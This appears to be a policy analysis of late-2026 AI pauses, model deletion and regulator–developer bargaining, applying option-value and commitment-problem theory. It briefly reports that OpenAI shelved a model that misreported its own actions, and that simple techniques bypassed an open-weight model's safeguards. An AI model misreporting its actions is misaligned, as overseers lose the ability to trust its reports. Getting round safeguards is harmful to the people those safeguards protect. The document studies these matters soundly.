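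The six-week delay, the most publicised of these steps, may do the least to slow dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it sets them back by a median of two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he says this figure is probably slightly too low. In his model, the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress he expects.

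Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The two views are partly compatible, since Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales of its next model while its researchers lose very little time.

Outsiders can check only some of these stops. Most of the entries below are inferences from the nature of each stop. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside the company.

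| Stop | Who can check it | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pause | OpenAI's staff, and any evaluators it admits | Very easily; it ended after 11 days |
| OpenAI's abandoned training run | The same | Easily if OpenAI kept a copy; otherwise by training again |
| No release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anyone, for public release; only insiders, for use by staff | Very easily, though its successor leaves little reason to |
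| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's staff and embedded evaluators | Very easily |
| Anthropic's release pause | Anyone, once its scope is clear | Very easily |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's staff and embedded evaluators | It ends by itself |

All of these are suspensions, apart from the abandoned run if OpenAI kept no copy.

### What Amodei wants from government

Amodei has asked for progressively stricter rules during 2026. In June he proposed mandatory technical testing modeled on aviation regulation. In September he called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, outlines a possible law.

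Under that law, developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. In particular, it would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. For an initial 60 to 90 days, developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

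In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new law should not protect a developer from being sued. He is therefore not asking for two assurances that a company might be expected to want.

He does ask the government to limit its discretion by following a defined administrative process when it decides to block a model, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Anthropic had good reason to want this after the June order, which came with no published criteria. Lifland supports giving the government the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He would rather cap the computing power that developers use for AI research.

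The other assurance is that the same rules would bind rivals. Suppose a developer is 80 days ahead of its nearest rival and waits 75 days before using its new model in research. If it waits alone, the rival could almost catch up. If both must wait, the developer still loses time but keeps its lead of about 80 days.

This may partly explain why Anthropic accepted a 14-day wait for itself while proposing 60 to 90 days for everyone, though a company might also start with a short wait to learn how to run one. The longer wait would have a much larger effect. Lifland estimates that a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

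Developers cannot easily give each other the same assurance by agreement, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law by restricting competition. Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's public support for a slowdown had already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. A law requiring every developer to wait would remove most of that risk, because developers would not need to make an agreement with each other.

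An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei says the American lead over them is rarely more than six to 12 months, and he wants tighter chip export controls to protect it. Neither government welcomed his September plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic and several other companies have since signed an accord with the White House promising to police themselves. Each company now has a promise from its American rivals, but no law enforces it.

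### Would any assurance be enough for a full stop?

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Assurances about rivals could address only the first of these reasons. Even if China verifiably stopped too, Amodei might still object that a pause would delay cures for diseases. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant developer, and suspects that he would not. The answer matters to a regulator because a developer worried only about rivals might agree to stop once those rivals were bound to stop too, whereas one that thinks stopping is wrong in itself would have to be compensated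 or forced.

Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei, by contrast, would slow down but keep developing while governments negotiate.

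Amodei's promise to stop if safety proves impossible gives a regulator little to rely on. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei does not explain how he would find out he was wrong. The promise also includes no test and no outside judge.

### Promises to stop in safety policies

Developers have made more precise promises in their safety policies, in the form of if-then commitments. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place or hold the model back. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these commitments to an early version of a product that a company releases and then keeps improving, and argues that waiting for mature research could take decades. But a policy that the developer expects to revise is a weak assurance, because the developer may revise it just as a model is about to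 meet the condition.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in 2023, Anthropic sorted safety measures into numbered levels and promised to define level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define level 4 as promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it did have capability thresholds for level 4. Those thresholds lacked the detailed warning-sign tests the company had originally promised.

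Anthropic also promised in the 2023 policy to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. In February 2026, it narrowed that promise, which now depends partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead. Its reasoning is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones may set the pace of development. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar clause. OpenAI may relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and say so publicly.

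Such clauses make the demand for assurances part of the policy. They also let one careless developer weaken the others' promises, which is a practical argument for a law.

OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires the company to halt development of any model at the highest risk level, "Critical", until it has specified strong enough safeguards. OpenAI has since placed both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra at that level for cybersecurity. It released GPT-6.2 Astra with what it called, in passages Mowshowitz quotes, its strongest safeguards yet. In practice, reaching the threshold led to more safeguards and a release, and OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were good enough.

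*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, had proposed a collective version of these halts. If one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, and the others would be told and pause related work. Everyone would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on voluntary promises, a contract, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett already saw antitrust law as an obstacle.

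On the day in September 2026 that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable. Anthropic's model may not have had the same faults, so a shared pause might not have applied to it. But OpenAI could see that its main rival would keep selling new models while OpenAI held back one of its own.

### A costly signal or a cheap one?

A voluntary stop can show a regulator that a developer takes safety seriously, but only if a less serious developer would be unwilling to copy it. Economists call such a stop a costly signal. If the developer gives up nothing by stopping, or even benefits, any developer could do the same, so the stop reveals little.

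Anthropic seems to have gained financially from its announcement, at least on the first day. Its shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At the valuation of around $1.3 trillion that Scripps News gives, the rise is worth roughly $200 billion. But one day's trading is poor evidence of why the shares rose. They had been on the market for less than two weeks, and some investors may have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

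Critics had suspected commercial motives for months. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June only days after it reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. By September some people saw Amodei's plan as a "marketing ploy ahead of the IPO", a reading that Alberto reports but sets aside. The IPO explains the November delay less well, because Anthropic had already raised $81 billion from the sale by then. But Anthropic still had a reputation to repair. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab.

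Anthropic was also progressing quickly when the delay began. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A short delay is easier for a company moving at that pace than for one struggling to keep up.

The staff transfers are better evidence of serious intent than the delay. More than 100 people who would have been building models are now doing other work, and a company that wanted only publicity could have announced a six-week delay without moving them. Embedded evaluators can also check whether the transfers happened.

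When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up an October launch on the eve of its developer conference and publicly admitted that the model misreported its own actions. But releasing the model would have been risky too, because Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. A company in that position might have held the model back out of legal caution alone.

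Anthropic faces a harder choice in January, when it must decide whether its safety work has gone well enough to begin pretraining. Extending the delay would give OpenAI more time in the lead. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of multistep professional work, at a twentieth of the cost.

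## How does uncertainty about the future change the price of a permanent stop?

A delay from November to January lets Anthropic use whatever its safety staff learn in the meantime before it decides. A developer that deletes a model must decide with what it knows that day and can't reconsider later. It loses something by giving up that chance, even if it and the regulator both keep every promise. For now, this section assumes that they do, and that their only difficulty is not knowing what will happen next year.

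### Option value

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out how to price a lost choice. They considered whether to develop a wilderness whose future value nobody knows. Authorities who preserve it can still build if they later learn that development is worth more, but once they build, they cannot get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that the authorities should count this loss of options as a cost of building, even if they are indifferent to risk.

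Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who replaces every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible action too often, because the average leaves out the chance to change plans when new information arrives. Option value is the value of that chance, and there is none if nothing useful will be learned before the choice has to be made anyway.

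Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, the owner of an oil tanker that is losing money can either scrap the ship or lay it up and pay for its upkeep. If freight rates recover, returning a laid-up ship to service costs far less than buying a new one, so it can make sense to keep paying for a ship that earns nothing. Withdrawing a model and storing its weights is like laying up the tanker, and deleting the weights is like scrapping it.

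### Deletion or suspension

Suppose a developer has withdrawn a flaw-finding model, and the regulator now wants the weights deleted. Within a year, both sides will learn whether the capability has proved safe to use or has become necessary because attackers have something similar. Let p be the chance that at least one of these happens. Using invented figures, suppose the model is worth $100 million to the developer in that case and nothing otherwise, and that storing the weights securely for the year costs $5 million. Deletion then costs the developer the expected value of keeping the weights, which is (100p − 5) million dollars.

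The regulator sees a 2% chance that someone will steal the weights or restart the model without permission during the year in storage. Either event would cause harm of 1,000. Deletion removes this expected harm of 20, so the regulator would pay up to 20 for it.

Deletion is worth 20 to the regulator. At p = 0.4, it costs the developer 35, so no price is acceptable to both. At p = 0.1, it costs the developer 5, and both would accept any price from 5 to 20. A deal is possible only up to p = 0.25, where the developer's cost reaches 20. Below p = 0.05, the developer would delete the model without payment, because storing it costs more than its expected value.

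A year's wait costs the two sides a combined 25, 5 in storage and 20 in risk, and brings in 100p, so waiting is worth it for the pair if p is above a quarter. A payment can shift the loss from one side to the other, but it cannot make deletion worthwhile for the pair when waiting is better.

The option value depends on the assumption that bad news makes the model worth zero rather than a negative amount. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model would cost the developer 50 in lawsuits and lost customers. At p = 0.1, a developer that had to release or delete the model today would delete it, because it would expect to lose 35 by releasing it. If it can wait a year for the news, it can leave the model in storage if the news is bad, so it expects to gain 5 by keeping the weights even though it would not release the model today.

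More uncertainty makes the stored model worth more, even if the average outcome stays the same. If release has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 50, the average outcome is a gain of 25, and the right to wait and see is worth 45 after storage costs. If the range widens to a gain of 200 or a loss of 150, the average is still 25, but the right to wait is worth 95, because the developer can take the larger gain and decline the larger loss. A regulator should therefore expect the highest asking prices for capabilities whose future is least clear.

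A longer wait for the answer has the opposite effect. If the answer takes three years, storage costs 15, and a 2% annual risk adds up to nearly 6%. At p = 0.4, deletion then costs the developer 25 and saves the regulator about 59, so a deal becomes possible. A developer that asks to keep its weights until more is known should be able to say when that will be.

The original figures also leave out the public's use of the model. Suppose hospitals, banks and software companies would lose 100 without the capability if it proves safe or needed. At p = 0.1, the regulator's gain from deletion falls from 20 to 10, and a deal is still possible. At p = 0.4, the regulator would lose 20 from deletion, so it should refuse even if the developer offers to delete for free.

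If a theft would do much more harm, say 10,000, deletion is worth 200 to the regulator, which is more than the developer could lose at any value of p.

| Case | Developer's cost at p = 0.4 | Regulator's gain at p = 0.4 | A deal exists if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 35 | 20 | 0.25 |
| The answer takes three years | 25 | 59 | 0.74 |
| The public also loses a tool worth 100 | 35 | −20 | 0.125 |
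| A theft does harm of 10,000 | 35 | 200 | Any value |
| Lost public tool and harm of 10,000 | 35 | 160 | Any value |

### Nobody knows p

The arithmetic assumes that both sides know p and agree on it. Nelson (2018) argues in *Arms Control as Uncertainty Management* that arms negotiators rarely do. They lack both facts and reliable probabilities, and their estimates are often artificial or subjective. She finds that they fall back on shortcuts such as planning for the worst case. A developer that did this would treat p as close to 1 and ask for about 95, which is more than a regulator with 20 to gain would pay.

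The break-even value of p is more useful here than an estimate of p, because the regulator only needs to know whether p is below 0.25. But the break-even depends on the chance of theft, which is just as hard to estimate. Two honest analysts could easily put that chance at 1% and 5%, which would give break-evens of 0.15 and 0.55.

The developer also has its usual reason to bluff, because it probably knows more about p than the regulator does. Urpelainen (2012), in *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation*, modelled a similar problem in which states choose between shallow cooperation, which they can reverse fairly easily, and deep cooperation. Deep cooperation is hard to reverse and leaves some states much worse off if it later breaks down. Only the state itself knows how exposed it is, so a state with little to lose will claim to have a lot to lose, to collect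 compensation or avoid paying it. Deep cooperation can then fail even when promises are enforceable and the gains are large enough to compensate every loser.

The same thing can happen in the deletion example. Suppose the regulator can make only one offer and thinks p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.24. Deletion costs the developer 5 in the first case and 19 in the second, so a worthwhile deal exists in both. An offer of 19 always succeeds but leaves the regulator a gain of only 1. An offer of 6 succeeds half the time and leaves a gain of 14 when it does, for an average of 7. The regulator does better with the low offer, so half the time it misses a deal that would have suited both sides.

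Urpelainen notes that states usually respond by keeping cooperation shallow. Here, that would mean settling for a suspension instead of a permanent stop. He also considers signals that only a truly exposed state would find worth sending, but doubts that many such signals exist. A regulator also has public information about much of what determines p. For example, anyone can measure how quickly other developers are catching up.

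### How far behind the rivals are

The most useful measurements concern open-weight models. Once developers publish the weights, anyone can download them, including attackers, and no regulator can withdraw them.

In cybersecurity, the leading open-weight model this autumn was GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August. It matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI. The US government estimates the gap at around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

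The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to have narrowed since last year. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two open-weight models from the first half of 2026 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The better of them, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as a closed model four months older, but in simulated attacks on whole networks it only matched a model nearly seven months older. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of a closed model released four months before it.

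The lag across all abilities is shorter on some measures. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so a regulator who checks it at a single moment could misjudge it by a month or more. Epoch AI smooths out this variation by averaging, and found an overall lag of four months in the first part of 2026.

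All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. In a bargain over an unreleased capability, the lag is longer because it is measured from when the developer first has the capability.

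The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, is an example of a lag of this length. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by late September *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 was similarly good at building complete exploits. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a rival as unsafe, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity.

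The rivals were further behind on longer attacks. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set. A regulator should therefore ask how far rivals lag on the specific capability it wants stopped. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that open-weight models had already made the dispute about who should have Mythos irrelevant. That was premature, since AISI found GLM-5.2 level with models from before April's large jump. By August, GLM-5.3 had closed much of the gap in exploit writing, but much less of it in running a whole attack.

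### The falling cost of building it again

Rivals catch up partly because each capability gets cheaper to build. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, reaching today's level of ability would take about a sixth as much computing next year and about a thirty-sixth the year after. The total cost probably falls more slowly, because developers also pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

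Running a model also gets cheaper. According to Mozilla figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, the price of performance comparable to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell fiftyfold in three years, which is a bit less than fourfold a year. Most people who download the largest models still can't run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's set-up for running it lists at least 64 specialised chips. A government or a well-funded criminal group could manage that, but a lone hacker would probably have to rent access.

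Developers may not even have to start from scratch to regain a deleted capability. Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the stage after pretraining, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) adds that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. A developer that deleted its flaw-finding model but kept the base model could presumably restore the capability the same way. A deletion agreement would have to cover the base model too, or the regulator would be paying for something closer to a suspension than a permanent stop.

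### Why catch-up works against a deal from both sides

Suppose an open-weight model with the same ability appears halfway through the year in the deletion example. From then on, attackers can download that ability, so they gain nothing more by stealing the developer's weights. Deletion therefore spares the regulator only the first six months of risk, and the regulator's gain falls from 20 to 10. If the open-weight model appears after four months instead, the gain is less than 7.

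The rival model also makes the developer's model more useful, because the developer's customers now need protection against attackers who have the same skill. If this raises p from 0.1 to 0.3, the developer's cost rises from 5 to 25. Without the rival, a deal would have left the two sides a surplus of 15 to share, but now the developer's lowest price is 15 more than the regulator's highest offer.

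The events of 2026 fit this pattern. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open model arrived. If Anthropic had deleted the model in April, GLM-5.3 would probably still have come out in August, and defenders would have faced it without having found those vulnerabilities. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. If the leading developer deletes its model, its rivals still need months to catch up, but defenders lose their best tool for preparing during that time.

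A government can also lose time while it deliberates. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 appeared in June while the Trump administration was still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

But catch-up can also make a capability less valuable to keep. When a free equivalent exists, customers may stop paying for the original, and defenders can use the free model too. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked closed models for help during a cyberattack, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It defended itself with one of Z.ai's GLM models instead, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on the open-weight market. If the open model in the example halves the value of the developer's own model, deletion at p = 0.3 costs 10, exactly what the regulator would pay. The developer has a better case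 for keeping its model when the rival's is secret, because a secret model in hostile hands threatens the developer's customers and they can't use it to defend themselves.

The argument also assumes that rivals will catch up on the same date whatever the leader does, but they might not if they learn from the leader's models. In July the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, @IT reports. If distillation explains much of the catch-up, a leader that stops early also slows its followers, and its stop achieves more than it does in the example. GLM-5.3 is weak evidence that distillation matters this much, because the public never had access to Mythos Preview, though Z.ai would have little reason to advertise copying from anyone.

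An enforceable rule that held rivals back for the year would return the regulator's gain to 20 and lower p, perhaps to its original 0.1. A promise about rivals could therefore be worth more than a cash payment, which does not change the risks.

### Catastrophe is irreversible too

A regulator can reverse the example's assumption that deletion is the irreversible choice and storage the safe way to wait. The regulator can argue that deletion is more flexible, because society can train another model after deleting one but may not recover from a catastrophe. This fits Arrow and Fisher's theory, which began as an argument for caution. Storage also carries a risk of theft, and once thieves have a model's weights, nobody can get every copy back. AISI makes the same point about weights that a developer publishes.

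Pindyck examined the same conflict in pollution policy in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Society has a reason to wait, because a strict policy commits it to spending it cannot recover, but also a reason to act early, because it cannot repair the damage from lasting pollution. Theory alone cannot determine which reason is stronger, since that depends on how large each loss is and how hard it would be to reverse.

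The loss from deleting an AI model is usually easier to repair. Suppose that rebuilding the model would cost 60 today and, at Ho and colleagues' rate, 10 next year. If the developer could rebuild it instantly, deletion at p = 0.4 would cost it nothing, because the expected cost of rebuilding is 4 and deletion saves 5 in storage. But retraining takes months. If the delay wastes half the model's value, a developer that turns out to need the model loses 50 on top of the 10 for rebuilding. The expected cost of deletion is then 19 (0.4 × 60, minus the 5 saved on storage), which is just within what the regulator would pay. The developer's case for keeping the weights therefore rests mostly on needing the model at short notice. A developer facing a sudden wave of attacks might have that need, but one that only hopes to sell the model again some day would not.

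Low rebuilding costs also make the stop less permanent, and they help every other developer as much as the one that deleted the capability. The regulator pays less for the stop but gets a shorter period of safety.

Very large potential harm seems to settle the matter in the regulator's favour. With a 2% chance of theft, any harm above 4,750 makes deletion worthwhile, even if the developer is certain to need the model. A regulator who thinks a theft could kill millions of people might conclude that p is irrelevant. The regulator might also reasonably pay more than the expected harm to avoid a disaster, as people do when they buy insurance.

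Deletion can also make a catastrophe more likely, which weakens this reasoning. If keeping a flaw-finding model would cut the chance of an equally destructive attack from some other source by two percentage points, that benefit would cancel the 2% risk of theft, however large the harm. This is a realistic concern in cybersecurity. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). Defenders facing attacks that cheap have to find and repair flaws faster, and a stronger private model would help them.

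Better storage also weakens the case for deletion. If joint custody or tighter security cut the chance of theft from 2% to 0.5%, deletion would spare the regulator only 5, and the two sides could reach a deal only if p were below 0.1. The regulator could suspend the model now and ask for deletion later, after bad news had lowered the price the developer would accept.

The case for an immediate permanent stop is strongest when a capability has few defensive uses, would do enormous harm in the wrong hands, and is still far beyond what rivals can build. Practical help with making a nerve agent might meet the first two conditions. Finding software flaws has many defensive uses, and since August it has largely no longer been far beyond what rivals can build.

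## Why might one side demand assurances before it acts?

The deletion example has so far assumed that both sides keep their promises. If either side might break its promise, a commitment problem can block even a deal that would benefit both. At p = 0.4, deletion costs the developer $35 million and is worth only $20 million to the regulator, so money alone cannot produce a deal. Suppose the regulator can also offer an assurance, such as a promise to hold rivals to the same rule for several years. The assurance is worth $50 million to the developer, and the enforcement and political trouble it brings the regulator are equivalent to a $10 million loss. If both sides keep their promises, the developer ends up $15 million better off and the regulator $10 million better off.

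If the developer deletes first, the regulator has already gained 20 and can save 10 by breaking its promise. If the regulator keeps its promise first, the developer has already gained 50 and can save 35 by keeping a copy.

### Concessions that give away leverage

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when some peaceful deal would leave both better off. His two answers were private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem can arise without bad motives or ignorance, because two states may understand each other perfectly and still be unable to rely on each other.

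Fearon compares rival states to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often keep people honest because a victim can retaliate later, but a dead gunslinger can't. A developer that has deleted a model is still in business, but it has less to retaliate with if the regulator breaks its word.

The problem is worse when the concession changes who has leverage later. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so may have helped cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

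Model weights are like the islands that the Soviet Union demanded from Finland in 1939, because giving them up weakens the holder's position in later bargaining. While the developer has the weights, it can respond to a broken promise by restoring the model, which gives the regulator a reason to keep its word. Once the developer deletes them, the regulator can withdraw its assurance or demand the base model next. The developer is in a better position than Finland was because it has other products to bargain with and can appeal to courts, though a court can help only if it will enforce the regulator's promise.

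Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) derives a general condition for how large a loss of leverage must be to prevent a deal. In his model, two sides share a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future shares. One possible reason he gives is that one Congress cannot bind another. Each side can also use its power to secure a share alone, at some cost. Bargaining breaks down if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus, which is what remains after each side receives what it could secure alone.

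In Powell's model of war between patient states, if fighting destroys a fifth of what they are fighting over, peace fails when one side's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If fighting destroys half, no shift is large enough to cause war. By analogy, a developer that can cheaply fight a regulator in court has less reason to accept a deal that weakens it later.

Small concessions are less likely than large ones to make bargaining break down. Powell describes a model from Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), in which each piece of territory that changes hands makes its new owner slightly stronger. The states never fight, because the side making the demands keeps each one small enough that the other prefers conceding to fighting, but the conceding side keeps losing territory. Bargaining breaks down only if power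 shifts abruptly, as when a mountain pass changes hands. Deleting the last copy of a model's weights would also shift power abruptly.

Thomas Chadefaux, in *Bargaining over power* (2011), objects that the side about to gain power could give some of it up in advance. States do this when they scrap weapons or pull troops back from a border. In his basic model, shifts in power never cause war if the sides can bargain over the sources of that power. A regulator could try something similar by handing decisions about the developer to an independent body, as governments do when they let central banks set interest rates.

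Chadefaux also finds exceptions, including unequal patience, third parties, domestic politics and forms of power that are hard to trade. Several of these probably apply to AI. Rival developers are not part of the negotiations, a legislature can overrule the ministry that is negotiating, and a ministry cannot lend its legal authority to a company. Regulators could try an approach based on his argument, but the developer would still have reason to worry.

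### Who should go first?

A developer that goes first gives up 35 for a chance to gain 50, so it should delete the capability only if it thinks the regulator is at least 70% likely to keep its promise. A regulator that goes first gives up 10 for a chance to gain 20, so it needs at least a 50% chance that the deletion will be real.

Suppose the developer puts the chance that the regulator will keep its side of the deal at only 60%, because an election is coming. The regulator puts the chance that the developer will keep its side at only 40%, because weights are easy to copy and hide. The developer would lose 5 on average by going first, and the regulator would lose 2, so both refuse and miss a combined gain of 25. Both estimates can be right, since one is about politics and the other is about hidden copies, but each side would see the other's refusal as bad faith.

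Better terms can lower these thresholds. If the regulator finds an assurance that lowers its own payoff by only 4, it needs only a 20% chance of real deletion to go first. If it offers an assurance worth 100 to the developer, the developer needs only a 35% chance that the regulator will deliver. The thresholds can also rise. A regulator may relax its other defences if it believes a false claim of deletion. If that adds a loss of 10, the regulator needs a 67% chance of real deletion to go first.

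Acting at the same time does not solve the problem, because the developer can delete its files quickly, while the regulator must hold rivals to the rule for years. Even if both sides sign and start on the same day, the developer will finish its part long before the regulator does.

### Successors and hold-up

Even an honest regulator may be unable to offer a developer a 70% chance that its promise will last. Suppose the current officials would certainly keep the promise, but each year there is a 10% chance that new officials will take over and drop it. The promise then has a 73% chance of lasting three years and a 66% chance of lasting four. A developer that needs at least a 70% chance of four years' protection from rivals should therefore refuse to go first, even if it trusts the current officials.

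One side might demand assurances first because the people who make a promise may leave or change their minds before the time comes to keep it. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could reassure rival states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The same problem applies to AI developers. Anthropic, for example, narrowed its 2023 promise to pause.

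A second difficulty is the power shift problem: a side becomes more tempted to break its promise as it gains power. A regulator that would lose 10 units by keeping an assurance today might lose 30 by keeping it in two years, when rival developers have grown and are lobbying hard against the rule. A developer should therefore judge the promise by how much the regulator would lose by keeping it later.

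The regulator can also exploit the developer without breaking the promise. Economists call it hold-up when one side makes an investment it cannot recover and the other side may then decide how to divide the gains. For example, if a supplier builds a factory to serve one customer, the customer may then want a lower price. A supplier that expects this may never build the factory.

Deletion is an investment of this kind. Once the developer has deleted, it cannot recover its 35, so it would accept any new condition that leaves it with some of the 50 it is waiting for. If the regulator adds reporting duties that reduce the 50 by 30, the developer will agree to them and finish 15 worse off than if it had never made a deal. The regulator could present the new duties as a clarification of the old ones.

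Hold-up can also hurt the regulator. If it has already spent 10 to get a rule for rivals through the legislature, it would pay up to 20 more to secure the deletion. A developer that then asks for another 15 will probably get it, leaving the regulator 5 worse off than without a deal. Each side therefore has reason to fear going first, even if it expects the other to do its part in the end.

### What makes a promise believable?

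Words alone reveal little about a side's intentions. Fearon's 1995 article includes a model in which one state announces what it would fight for before the other makes a demand. If the state loses nothing by making the announcement, it does not change the demand or the risk of war, because every state would make whichever announcement brought it the best treatment, whatever its real intentions.

Costly signals can work better, but the type of cost matters. Patell and Guest sort signals by when the sender incurs the cost and whether it depends on later behaviour. The table applies their four types to the regulator's promise, using invented examples and figures.

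| Type of signal | When the cost falls | Example | Does it make the promise believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever the regulator does later | Setting up an office to supervise rivals | No, because a cheat would pay it too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever the regulator does | Running that office each year | No, for the same reason |
| Tying hands | Later, if the regulator breaks the promise | A public pledge that would embarrass a minister who broke it | Yes, if breaking it costs more than 10 |
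| Reducible cost | Now, but the regulator recovers it by keeping the promise | A refundable deposit | Yes, if the deposit is more than 10 |

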